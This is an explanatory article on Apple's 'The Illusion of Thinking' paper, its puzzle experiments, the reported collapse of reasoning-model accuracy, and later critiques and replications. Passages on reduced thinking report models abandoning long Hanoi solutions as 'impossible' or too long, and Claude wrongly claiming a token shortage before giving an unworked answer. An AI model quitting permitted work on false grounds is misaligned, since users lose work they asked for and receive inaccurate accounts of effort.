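# Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking": the puzzle experiments and the reported collapse of reasoning

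## The paper, its four puzzles and how answers were scored

*The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, is an Apple research paper about the limits of AI models that write out long working before they answer. The researchers gave such models four logic puzzles and gradually made each puzzle larger. They reported that past a certain size the models stopped solving the puzzles altogether, and that near that point the working grew shorter instead of longer. Critics published replies within days of the paper's release.

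Parshin Shojaee and Iman Mirzadeh are equal first authors, and Shojaee did the work during an internship at Apple. The other four authors are Keivan Alizadeh, Maxwell Horton, Samy Bengio and Mehrdad Farajtabar. The paper appeared in the 2025 proceedings of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference, and the authors posted a revised version on the preprint server arXiv in November 2025.

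The versions differ in important ways. After the June version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the largest Tower of Hanoi cases. For the conference, they added another pair of models and an appendix that answers the main criticisms. They also toned down some wording. The abstract on Apple's research site ends with "crucial questions about their true reasoning capabilities", while the conference abstract omits "crucial" and "true".

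A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. A standard model answers more or less directly. A reasoning model is a language model trained further, largely by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that reach a correct result), so that it first writes a long stretch of working in which it tries an approach, checks it and sometimes starts again. The authors call these large reasoning models, or LRMs. Researchers call the working a chain of thought, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes it as synthetic text that a model emits before it arrives at an answer. This text is the "thinking" in the paper's title, and the authors measure how much effort a model puts into a problem by counting the tokens in it, called thinking tokens.

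### Why the authors left mathematics tests

By early 2025 reasoning models scored well on mathematics and coding tests, and it was unclear why. Shojaee and colleagues list three possible explanations: the models may have seen more of the material the tests draw on, the far greater computing they use per answer may help, or reinforcement learning may have given them better ways to reason. The authors first compared models on three existing tests: MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, and the 2024 and 2025 editions of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students.

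A comparison of this kind has to allow for cost, because a reasoning model may write many times as much text per problem as a standard one. The authors therefore gave both kinds of model the same total number of tokens and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a reasoning model writes 10,000 tokens on a problem and a standard model writes 1,000. The standard model can then make ten attempts with the same number of tokens. If it is right 30% of the time on each attempt, the chance that at least one of the ten is right is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. This measure is generous because somebody would still have to pick the right answer out of the ten. "The Illusion of Thinking" treats it as an upper bound on what a model can do.

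Reasoning and standard models scored about the same on MATH-500. The reasoning models did better on AIME 2024, and their lead grew on AIME 2025. One explanation is that the AIME problems are harder and that long working helps on hard problems. The other is contamination, in which test questions and their answers leak onto the web and from there into training data. A standard model could answer a leaked question from memory, without any working, but would lose that advantage on a newer exam.

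Shojaee and colleagues had one piece of evidence against the first explanation. Human contestants scored higher on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, so the newer exam was if anything easier, yet the models did worse on it. This evidence is only suggestive, because different people sat the two exams and problems that are easy for teenagers may not be easy for a language model. Shojaee and colleagues were more careful here too in the conference version, where they wrote that the gap on AIME 2024 only "slightly widens" and referred to "some degree of" contamination.

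Tests whose difficulty nobody can adjust could not rule out either explanation, so the authors turned to puzzles. They wanted problems whose size they could set exactly, whose rules fit in the prompt so that a model would need no outside knowledge, and whose solutions a program could check step by step. They also wanted to avoid contamination, but the puzzles do so only in part. Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, and in one thinking text printed in the paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet introduces it as "a classic problem with a well-known solution algorithm". The puzzles do let researchers change the size of a problem while keeping everything else the same.

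### The four puzzles

**Tower of Hanoi** has three pegs and N disks of different sizes. The disks start on the first peg, largest at the bottom, and have to end up on the third. Each move transfers the top disk from one peg to another, and a larger disk may never rest on a smaller one. The N − 1 smaller disks have to move to the spare peg before the largest disk can move, and then move again to go on top of it. The shortest solution therefore takes T(N) = 2T(N − 1) + 1 moves. Since T(1) = 1, T(N) = 2^N − 1. Three disks take seven moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

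The models had to give the whole solution as a list, with each move in the form [disk, from peg, to peg]. Disk 1 is the smallest and the pegs have the numbers 0, 1 and 2. For three disks the answer looks like this:

`moves = [[1, 0, 2], [2, 0, 1], [1, 2, 1], [3, 0, 2], [1, 1, 0], [2, 1, 2], [1, 0, 2]]`

The table follows the disks through these moves, listing each peg from bottom to top.

| Move | Entry | Peg 0 | Peg 1 | Peg 2 |
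|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 3, 2, 1 | empty | empty |
| 1 | [1, 0, 2] | 3, 2 | empty | 1 |
| 2 | [2, 0, 1] | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | [1, 2, 1] | 3 | 2, 1 | empty |
| 4 | [3, 0, 2] | empty | 2, 1 | 3 |
| 5 | [1, 1, 0] | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | [2, 1, 2] | 1 | empty | 3, 2 |
| 7 | [1, 0, 2] | empty | empty | 3, 2, 1 |

The first three moves put the two smaller disks on the middle peg, the fourth moves the largest disk, and the last three stack the smaller disks on top of it. The paper's prompt included this list as an example of the format, so a model could pass the three-disk puzzle by copying it.

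**Checker Jumping** uses a row of 2N + 1 squares, with N red checkers on the left, N blue ones on the right and one empty square between them. The aim is to swap the positions of the two colours. Red checkers move only to the right and blue ones only to the left. A checker can slide into the empty square from an adjacent square, or jump into it over exactly one checker of the other colour.

The shortest solution has (N + 1)² − 1 moves. Every red checker has to pass every blue one, and only a jump can do that, so there are N² jumps. Each of the 2N checkers has to travel N + 1 squares, for a total of 2N(N + 1). Each jump covers two squares, so the jumps account for 2N² of these and the remaining 2N are slides. The total is N² + 2N moves, which equals (N + 1)² − 1. Since no checker can go back, every legal solution has this length, which is 15 moves for three checkers of each colour and 120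 for ten.

**River Crossing** is a variant of the old missionaries and cannibals problem. N actors and their N agents must all cross from the left bank of a river to the right. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there, and this rule applies in the boat and on both banks. The boat cannot cross empty. It holds two people when there are two or three pairs, and three people when there are more. Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment on the June version, that the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-person boat. Each entry in the move list names the people in the boat. Two pairs take five crossings and three pairs take eleven, and *The Illusion of Thinking* describes the growth in crossings as close to linear in N.

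**Blocks World** starts with N lettered blocks in two stacks, in alphabetical order, with a third position left empty. Only the top block of a stack can move, onto another stack or into an empty position. The goal is a single stack on the first position in which blocks from the two original stacks alternate. With four blocks, the stacks A, B and C, D (bottom to top) must become D, B, C, A. Seven moves are enough: B goes onto D, A goes to the empty position, B goes onto A, and then D, B, C and A go to the first position in that order. Here too the number of moves grows roughly in proportion to N, and the authors tested the puzzle with well over 20 blocks.

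The same N therefore requires very different numbers of moves in different puzzles. Ten disks need over a thousand moves, ten checkers a side need 120, and ten blocks need far fewer. The length of the solution, which Shojaee and colleagues call compositional depth, is also a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is. Lawsen observes that in Tower of Hanoi a simple rule determines each move, however long the solution is, whereas Blocks World offers many possible moves at each step. Shojaee and colleagues caution that they use problem size mainly to track a model's performance within one puzzle, and that comparisons between puzzles depend on the model's training data.

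### Models, budget and scoring

"The Illusion of Thinking" mainly compares two pairs of models, with both models in each pair built on the same base. The first pair is Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off. The second is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the same company's standard model, DeepSeek-V3. Apple's researchers chose these models because their thinking text can be inspected. OpenAI did not show o3-mini's thinking text, so the researchers used that model, at medium and high effort, only to measure accuracy and count thinking tokens. They also ran a smaller reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and added the pair QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B for the conference version. All of these models date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced them.

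The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The researchers collected 25 attempts from each model at each size of each puzzle. They set the temperature to 1.0, which leaves some randomness in the choice of words, so two attempts at the same puzzle can differ. They analysed only the attempts that followed the required answer format.

Twenty-five attempts are enough to show a fall from near-perfect scores to zero, but too few to distinguish a low success rate from a complete inability. A model that would succeed 11% of the time in the long run still has about a 5% chance of failing all 25 attempts. The filter adds a little more uncertainty, because a score may not rest on exactly 25 attempts. For instance, "The Illusion of Thinking" reports an accuracy of 18.2% for DeepSeek-R1 at eight disks, which no whole number of successes out of 25 would give.

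"The Illusion of Thinking" scores answers with a custom simulator for each puzzle, which plays through the move list in order and tests every move against the rules. In Tower of Hanoi, the simulator checks that the peg numbers exist, that the source peg holds a disk, that the named disk is on top, and that it does not land on a smaller one. In River Crossing, it checks the boat's load, whether the passengers are on the boat's side of the river, and whether every actor is safe after the crossing. An attempt counts as correct only if every move is legal and the final position matches the goal.

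One illegal move is thus enough to fail. In a River Crossing attempt with two pairs printed in the paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's five-move answer brings everyone across but fails because the third crossing puts actor 1 together with agent 2 while agent 1 is still on the other side. (The prompt already contained a correct five-move solution for two pairs, as its example of the format.) An answer with one mistake at move 250 scores the same as an answer with a mistake at move 1. To recover some of the lost detail, the paper also reports the first failure move, which is the position of the first illegal move in the list.

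The simulators do not require the shortest solution. In the four-block example above, an eight-move list with one wasted move passes, as does the seven-move list. In June, the authors did not tell the models this. Lawsen quotes their Blocks World prompt as "Find the minimum sequence of moves", and argues that a model following this instruction would search for the shortest solution without knowing that a longer one would pass. That can be much harder than finding a good solution, for which fast methods exist. Finding the shortest solution to Blocks World is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast on every large case.

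It is hard to tell how much this hurt the models' results. Finding a shortest solution is NP-hard for arbitrary arrangements of blocks, but the authors used one regular pattern throughout, for which it may be much easier. Still, a model could have spent part of its 64,000 tokens looking for a shortest solution when the simulator never checked for one. Shojaee and colleagues no longer ask for the minimum in the revised prompt, although the body of the paper still gives it as the puzzle's objective. The other puzzles do not have this problem to the same degree. The authors also asked for a minimum in Checker Jumping, but all legal solutions to that puzzle are equally long, and in Tower of Hanoi they asked only for a sequence of moves that reaches the goal.

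## Evidence from final answers: three regimes and the collapse

The main results of "The Illusion of Thinking" come from the models' final answers, which are lists of moves. Shojaee and colleagues divide these results into three regimes. On small puzzles, standard models match or beat reasoning models while writing far less. On medium-sized puzzles, reasoning models do better. On large puzzles, both kinds of model score at or near zero, a drop the authors call the collapse.

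### The three regimes

As in the mathematics tests, the authors compared pass@k at equal numbers of tokens, this time averaged over the four puzzles. On small puzzles, the standard models reached high scores with few tokens. On medium puzzles, extra attempts did not make up for their lack of long reasoning. On large puzzles, neither the standard nor the reasoning models improved with more tokens.

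Plain accuracy on each puzzle follows the same order. The reasoning models kept solving puzzles at sizes where their standard counterparts had begun to fail, but their accuracy eventually fell to zero too. Shojaee and colleagues tested five reasoning models for collapse, and all five collapsed, each at its own puzzle size. DeepSeek-R1, for example, succeeded in 18.2% of its attempts at Tower of Hanoi with eight disks and none with nine.

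Each result of zero accuracy on the large puzzles comes from about 25 attempts, so it does not prove that success is impossible. Pass@k does not settle the question, because its estimate is zero for any k when none of the attempts succeed.

The number of moves at which accuracy collapses varies by puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking solved five-disk Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, nearly every time, but it failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Accuracy on Checker Jumping collapsed at around four checkers a side, or 24 moves. In Blocks World, R1 still had some success until the puzzles reached 30 blocks.

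Shojaee and colleagues suggest that training data explains the difference, since River Crossing puzzles with many pairs are probably rare on the web. They could not check this because they had no access to the training data. The explanation is also weaker for three pairs than for larger numbers, because the textbook version of the closely related missionaries and cannibals problem has three of each.

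### Where the first mistake comes

The first failure move usually came early in the list.

| Puzzle | Moves in the shortest solution | Typical first failure |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, 8 disks | 255 | around move 40 to 50 |
| Tower of Hanoi, 10 disks | 1,023 | around move 100 |
| Tower of Hanoi, 12 disks | 4,095 | before move 50 |
| River Crossing, 3 pairs | 11 | around move 4 |

On average, the reasoning models made more correct moves before their first mistake than the standard ones, though their results varied more. At puzzle sizes where both scored zero, the standard model sometimes got further.

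The oddest result is that Claude went wrong sooner with twelve disks than with ten, even though the shortest twelve-disk solution begins with the entire ten-disk solution. To move twelve disks from peg 0 to peg 2, the standard method first moves eleven disks to peg 1, and to do that it first moves ten disks to peg 2. Claude wrote about 100 of these shared moves correctly when the puzzle had ten disks, but fewer than 50 when it had twelve.

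### River Crossing puzzles with no solution

The June version included River Crossing cases that Lawsen pointed out were unsolvable. It counted every attempt at them as a failure, so a model that correctly called the puzzle impossible would have scored zero. Apple's researchers have since dropped all cases with six or more pairs. They say the finding still holds because most models already fail at three pairs, which can be solved.

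Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues at the Spanish National Research Council reran the river-crossing puzzle with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They used only solvable cases and tested the model ten times on each. For N pairs and a boat that holds k people, a solution exists if k is at least 4 or if N is at most 2k − 1. Gemini reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which takes about 200 crossings. It struggled with four and five pairs in a three-person boat, where it used the most tokens and had its lowest success rates.

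The result for 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because a four-person boat allows a simple routine. Two pairs cross together, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across. Every actor stays with their own agent, so the safety rule never restricts a move, and the crossing takes 2N − 3 trips for N pairs, or 197 for 100 pairs. This routine is impossible with a three-person boat, which cannot hold two pairs. This supports the view of Shojaee and colleagues that a larger boat changes the nature of the puzzle and makes it a poorer test of planning.

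The replication is more of a problem for the Apple team on small puzzles. Gemini had little difficulty with the two-person boat, including in the three-pair puzzle on which the team bases its reply. The failure of the models Apple tested at three pairs therefore can't be generalized to reasoning models as a whole.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues argue that the hard cases are hard because they have few valid solutions. A three-person boat can get at most five pairs across, and near that limit almost every wrong choice leads to a dead end. A two-person boat can get at most three pairs across. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty in River Crossing, and a fall in accuracy as pairs are added may partly reflect how close each case is to the limit.

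### The length of the answer

The move list for Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles with each added disk, so it might not fit in the token budget. Lawsen estimated ten tokens per move, which puts the list at about 2,550 tokens for eight disks, 10,230 for ten and 40,950 for twelve. Thirteen disks would need 81,910 tokens, more than the budget of 64,000. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a set of automatically generated reasoning tests, uses a similar estimate of about 12 tokens per move.

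The budget therefore explains failures above twelve disks, and the authors removed those sizes from the revised paper. It does not explain a collapse at eight or nine, where the list takes up less than a tenth of the budget. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests instead that the models choose to stop early. (Some models do decline to write out long answers.)

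The prompt told the models to write out the complete list of moves whenever they explored a solution in their thinking text, so a list could appear more than once. The token budget has room for many copies at eight disks, but a second copy at twelve disks would exceed it, so results at that size remain doubtful.

The position of the first illegal move is better evidence against this objection. An answer that runs out of room should contain only legal moves until it breaks off, but these answers contained an illegal move long before that.

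Two groups tested the objection by asking for only a few moves at a time. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves, then started a new request from the position it had reached. They made ten attempts at each size from three to ten disks. The model still succeeded less often as disks were added, and it failed consistently from about eight disks. In a second version, two copies of the model took turns and shared a record of the moves. The copies began to struggle at four disks, mostly because they made legal moves back and forth without ever reaching the goal.

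Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, had models make one move at a time through a program that blocked illegal moves and showed the new position after each legal one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1 collapsed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote the whole answer at once. They tended to fall into loops, often repeating the same moves when they returned to an earlier position. This is weaker evidence about reasoning models, since the step-by-step test used only standard models and the authors ran each setting once. In a separate test of complete answers, which did include reasoning models, accuracy still collapsed even though no answer reached the 30,000-token limit.

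These experiments make it unlikely that long answers are the main cause. But they do not show that Hanoi moves are too hard for language models. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small standard model from OpenAI, to make all 1,048,575 moves of 20-disk Hanoi without a mistake.

Each call to the model asked for one move and supplied the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The researchers threw away answers that were too long or badly formatted, and kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the right one wins such a vote with probability

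p³ / (p³ + (1 − p)³).

At an error rate of one in a thousand, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves. Meyerson and colleagues also found that the error rate per move hardly changed as they added disks.

The model in this system never had to choose a strategy, keep track of the position over many moves or recover from a mistake. In the step-by-step tests that failed, the model had to do at least some of that work. The difficulty therefore seems to lie more in keeping to a correct plan over many moves than in any single move or in the number of tokens.

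### Small errors that add up

One illegal move fails the whole puzzle, so a model that gets nearly every move right can still fail a long one. If each move is correct with probability p, independently of the others, a list of n moves is correct with probability p^n. At 99% accuracy per move, the chance of a perfect list is 73% over 31 moves, 8% over 255 and about 1 in 29,000 over 1,023. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the length of list a model can complete at a chosen success rate s as ln(s)/ln(p). For s = 0.5 and p = 0.99 this is 69, so half of all attempts would contain an error by move 69.

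On this account, accuracy can collapse without a sudden loss of ability, and some of the results fit this explanation. R1's 18.2% success rate at eight disks corresponds to an error rate of about 0.67% per move. At the same error rate, R1 would succeed 3.3% of the time at nine disks and would fail all 25 attempts about 43% of the time. The drop from 18.2% to zero is therefore not evidence of a threshold between eight and nine disks.

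Shojaee and colleagues reply to a narrower version of the objection, that errors come from the random choice of words. They reran R1 at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable next token. The collapse remained, and it came earlier in two puzzles. In Tower of Hanoi, R1 now scored zero with eight disks. In Blocks World, it failed with four blocks, where it had scored 44.1% with random sampling.

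This makes random sampling an unlikely cause of the collapse, but it does not rule out a steady error rate. A model's most probable move can also be wrong, and then temperature zero produces the same mistake every time. The test is also less informative than its number of attempts suggests, because each size of each puzzle has a single starting position, so repeated runs at temperature zero should give nearly the same answer. A score of zero at eight disks amounts to about one failed attempt, which is likely for a model that succeeds 18.2% of the time. The failure at four blocks, which takes only seven moves, suggests that temperature zero harmed R1's answers in some way unrelated to length.

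Later work found repeatable errors of this kind. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave OpenAI's o4-mini the strategy and asked for one move and the resulting position. In Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, the error rate never exceeded 8% at any step. In Checker Jumping, most steps were almost free of errors, but with 12 or more checkers a side the model got a few steps wrong more than half the time. Voting did not help at those steps because the model kept giving the same wrong answer. It often miscounted long rows of identical checkers when it wrote out the new board. The Apple puzzles required only a list of moves, so this miscounting could affect the answer only through the model's working.

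A constant error rate per move also fails to explain the collapse for reasons that don't depend on the temperature-zero test. One is Claude's near-perfect score at five disks. If Claude solved 95% of five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves, its error rate was about 0.17% per move, and it should have solved about 66% of eight-disk puzzles. Even a 90% score at five disks would predict 42% at eight. Shojaee and colleagues instead report that Claude's accuracy had collapsed by eight disks.

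The positions of the first mistakes do not fit a constant error rate either. With a constant rate, the typical position should be almost the same at ten and twelve disks, since both lists are long enough for nearly every attempt to fail. It should certainly not come earlier at twelve, where the opening moves are identical. Chance can explain part of the reported gap of 50 moves or more. If the true average were move 70, the averages of two sets of 25 attempts would typically differ by about 20 moves. A gap that large would be unusual but not impossible, especially since the authors picked it out from many combinations of model and size.

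The error rate may instead change with the puzzle or over the course of an answer. In a simpler task, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. Accuracy on each step fell as the task went on, and changing the temperature did not alter the trend. Standard models also made more mistakes once their earlier answers contained mistakes, but the reasoning models tested for this effect did not show it. The effect cannot explain the first illegal move in a list, because no illegal move comes before it, although the thinking text may contain earlier mistakes.

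Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also report that a constant, independent error rate fits their data badly. They propose that small inaccuracies build up in the model's attention, the mechanism by which it picks out the relevant earlier tokens, and cause a wrong token once they pass a threshold. For a task of length c, their predicted accuracy is

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

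where Γ is the gamma function and γ its incomplete form. The number r measures the noise per token, and q is roughly the number of ways in which the output can go wrong. When q = 2 the formula reduces to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). If r is set so that accuracy is 50% at 69 moves, as in the earlier sum, the formula gives 97% at 31 moves, 5% at 255 and 0.3% at 1,023. Accuracy stays high for longer than under a constant error rate and then falls more steeply, which is closer to what the Apple team saw.

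To test the formula on Tower of Hanoi, Raju and Netrapalli asked R1 and two Gemini models for the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle. They shuffled the disk labels to keep the models from recalling a memorised solution, and gave them a simple rule for finding each move. Accuracy collapsed as c grew, following the predicted curve. They conclude that accumulated noise, rather than a failure of reasoning, causes the collapse.

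The fit only partly supports that conclusion. A curve with two adjustable numbers can match many smooth declines, whatever causes them, and the formula failed completely for one of the Gemini models on ordinary addition. The test also used ten disks throughout and varied only the number of moves requested, so it doesn't explain why Claude made its first mistake sooner with twelve disks than with ten.

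## Evidence from the thinking text and from supplying the algorithm

A move list shows where an attempt went wrong, but not what the model did before it answered, so Shojaee and colleagues also measured the length of the thinking text and searched it for solutions. In a separate experiment, they put the solution algorithm in the prompt.

### Less thinking on larger puzzles

The models at first wrote more thinking tokens as the puzzles grew. The count began to fall near the size at which accuracy collapsed, even though the models were mostly well below their token limits. The fall was steepest in o3-mini and mildest in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues take this as a sign of a fundamental limit on how reasoning effort scales with difficulty, but propose no mechanism.

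Critics offered the simpler explanation that the models recognise a tedious job and stop. In the blog post *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Sean Goedecke (2025) describes giving R1 the ten-disk Hanoi puzzle. R1 correctly worked out that the solution has 1,023 moves, wrote that generating them all manually "is impossible", and began to look for a shortcut. With fewer disks, it wrote complaints about the tedium but carried on.

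A rerun of the Hanoi test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in June 2025 gave a similar result. With nine or more disks, Claude wrote that the task needed too many tokens, stated the correct algorithm, and then gave a wrong move list without working it out. By Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, a nine-disk list takes about 5,100 tokens, less than a tenth of the budget, so Claude was wrong to say it needed too many. A list written this way could go wrong almost anywhere, which may be part of why Claude's first mistake came sooner with twelve disks than with ten.

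*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this behaviour is by giving six reasoning models Hanoi puzzles with two to twelve disks. Another language model then searched each thinking text for statements that the full answer would be too long to write out. The researchers call this "context anxiety" and count a failed attempt that contains it as giving up.

| Model | Share of failures classed as giving up | Accuracy at 8 disks |
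|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.4% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3% | 29% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 34% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 22% |

Giving up accounts for most failures in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1, the two reasoning models at the centre of the Apple paper, but only a minority in the other four models. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave up least often and still had the lowest accuracy at eight disks, so a model can also fail this puzzle while trying to solve it.

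These shares are rough. Three people labelled a sample of 50 thinking texts. Compared with their joint verdict, the automatic method had a false-positive rate of 21% and missed 20% of the real cases. The method also counts complaints that the model followed with an attempt, as R1 did on smaller puzzles. Some of the complaints were correct. In the wordier answer format that Igbinedion and colleagues used, Claude needs about 25 tokens per move, so a twelve-disk list would take about 102,000 tokens, more than its limit of 64,000.

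If giving up were the main cause of the collapse, a model trained not to give up should solve larger puzzles. Igbinedion and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, on correct thinking texts that contained no such complaints. They trained it only on puzzles with even numbers of disks and tested it on odd numbers. At seven disks, the rate of complaints fell from 63% to 34%, but accuracy rose only from one success in 30 (3.3%) to two (6.7%). After training on the full set of puzzles, the model produced as many as 38,000 tokens of thinking even when its answer was wrong. At least for this model, giving up shortened the thinking text but was not the main obstacle to solving the puzzle.

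### Puzzles with short solutions

Tedium is a poor explanation for the collapse when the answer is short. Accuracy collapsed at 24 moves in Checker Jumping and at 11 in River Crossing, and a model can write out either list of moves in a few hundred tokens. Goedecke later added a note to his post calling this the best counter-argument.

It therefore matters whether thinking also gets shorter in River Crossing and Checker Jumping, where the length of the answer would not explain the drop. Shojaee and colleagues plot token counts for three models on each of the four puzzles and report this drop in "most experiments". If "most" means at least seven of the twelve combinations of model and puzzle, at least one must involve River Crossing or Checker Jumping, because Hanoi and Blocks World account for only six.

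River Crossing is hard to interpret, though. The boat has two seats for three pairs but three seats for four pairs, so token counts before and after that change come from different puzzles. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found no fall in token use on River Crossing with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model used the most tokens on the cases it solved least often, although these take only about ten crossings.

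Their step-by-step version of Hanoi points the other way. Gemini had to give only a few moves per request, yet its token use per request still fell once the puzzle had more than about eight disks, which the length of the answer cannot fully explain. But when two copies of the model took turns, they kept using many tokens even though they failed.

Later studies also found both patterns. In *GIM* (2026), a set of test questions that each combine several kinds of thinking, essentially every model gave longer responses to harder questions. But that result is an average that includes many questions the models could answer, whereas in the Apple experiments length starts to fall near the difficulty at which the models stop solving the puzzles.

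*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) is a closer comparison because it reports failed attempts separately. On failed mathematics problems, Claude Opus 4.6 used an average of 101,700 tokens at the easiest of four levels and 73,900 at the hardest. DeepSeek V4 Pro's average fell from 79,100 to 54,800. Kimi K2.6's token use showed no such fall when successful and failed attempts were counted together.

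*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) found something similar with long logical deductions. For most models, the thinking text stopped growing as the deductions got longer. Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 increasingly answered that a statement was unprovable, although half the statements at every length were provable. The Qwen3.5 models instead kept writing until they ran out of tokens. Only some models cut their thinking short, then, which counts against a fundamental limit shared by all reasoning models. However, the behavior persists in models newer than those of early 2025.

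Longer thinking probably would not have rescued the failed attempts either. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), accuracy on the hardest questions stayed low whether a model's reasoning was short or long. Token count may also be a poor measure of effort. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod (2025) trained models from scratch on step-by-step records of a maze-solving algorithm, so the amount of work each maze required was known exactly. The length of the models' reasoning matched that amount only loosely on unfamiliar mazes, and more closely on mazes that resembled the training data.

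### Where correct solutions appear

Shojaee and colleagues prompted Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write out a full move list for every solution it considered. They could then extract the lists from its thinking text, run each one through the simulator and record how far into the text it appeared.

On small puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones, a pattern researchers call overthinking. On medium puzzles, it mostly reached correct solutions late, after wrong attempts. On large puzzles, it found no correct solution and often stayed with an early wrong one. In Tower of Hanoi, later solutions were less accurate than earlier ones with up to four disks and slightly more accurate with five to seven. With eight or more disks, accuracy was close to zero throughout.

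The method exaggerates overthinking on small puzzles. If Claude wrote the same list more than once, the researchers kept only the first copy. After Claude found the shortest Hanoi solution, they therefore discarded any repetition of it and counted only later lists that differed from it, which were likely to be wrong. Accuracy would then fall over the course of the text even if Claude kept returning to the correct answer.

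A two-disk Hanoi attempt printed in the paper shows this behaviour. Claude finds the correct three moves at once, then repeats or rechecks them six times. At one point it writes "Actually, I'm overthinking this". Some of the checking is reasonable, because Claude twice quotes the puzzle's goal line in a garbled form that seems to leave out disk 2, and stops to work out what it means. The attempt wastes tokens, but Claude never proposes a wrong solution.

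Harmful overthinking does occur, but it appears to reduce accuracy only slightly. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) tested a small, 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1 on the MATH-500 problems. They found 379 points at which the model would have given a correct answer if stopped. Letting it continue from there lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, and a few problems accounted for most of the loss. A perfect rule for when to stop would have raised the overall score by at most 1.8 points.

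The lack of correct solutions on large puzzles is evidence about the model's ability at eight disks. It is weaker evidence from nine disks upward, because Claude may not work through the moves there, and a thinking text without a serious attempt cannot contain a correct list even if the model could produce one.

The finding that models stay with an early mistake is better supported, because it also occurs in a very different task. *TuringSpace* (2026) tests models on interactive CAPTCHAs, the visual puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. In failed attempts by models that think at length, a wrong belief typically formed in the first steps, and more than four fifths of the reasoning then built on it. Models also invented observations more often when they thought longer, in 58% of the shortest quarter of these thinking texts and 85% of the longest.

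### A failed attempt with the answer in the prompt

Claude's failed River Crossing attempt with two pairs shows how such mistakes arise. The prompt introduced its five-move example with the words "you should return". The table shows that this example never leaves an actor (a) with the other pair's agent (A) unless the actor's own agent is also present.

| Crossing | In the boat | Left bank afterwards | Right bank afterwards |
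|---|---|---|---|
| 1, to the right | a2, A2 | a1, A1 | a2, A2 |
| 2, to the left | A2 | a1, A1, A2 | a2 |
| 3, to the right | A1, A2 | a1 | a2, A1, A2 |
| 4, to the left | A1 | a1, A1 | a2, A2 |
| 5, to the right | a1, A1 | empty | a1, A1, a2, A2 |

Every position is safe, so Claude could have passed by copying the list. Instead it began by sending both actors across, which is legal. It then wrote that neither actor could return, because they would meet the other agent without their own. This was wrong, because both agents were on the left bank. Claude next tried sending both agents across, and correctly rejected that plan because agent 1's return would leave actor 2 with the wrong agent.

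Claude then sent the first pair across and brought agent 1 back. It claimed that actor 2 was now with agent 1 and without agent 2, although agent 2 was on the same bank. Its fourth plan began with the first two crossings of the example list, which it rejected for the same mistaken reason.

For its final answer, Claude returned to the plan with the first pair without objecting to the position it had rejected earlier. It needed to send both agents across next, which would have given a mirror image of the example. Instead it sent the second pair and declared the solution "Perfect!", although this move left actor 1 with the wrong agent.

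In this attempt, Claude applied one rule inconsistently to four people. Tedium or a shortage of tokens can't explain the failure, since the solution has five moves and Claude tried several plans. However, the authors selected and shortened the attempt, so it doesn't show how often Claude made such mistakes.

### Supplying the algorithm

In another experiment, Shojaee and colleagues added an algorithm for solving the puzzle, written in pseudocode, to the usual Hanoi prompt. They expected this to help, because following a method should take much less work than finding one. Accuracy did not improve, and it collapsed at about the same number of disks as before. Goedecke describes the June results slightly more favourably, reporting a gain of one disk for some models.

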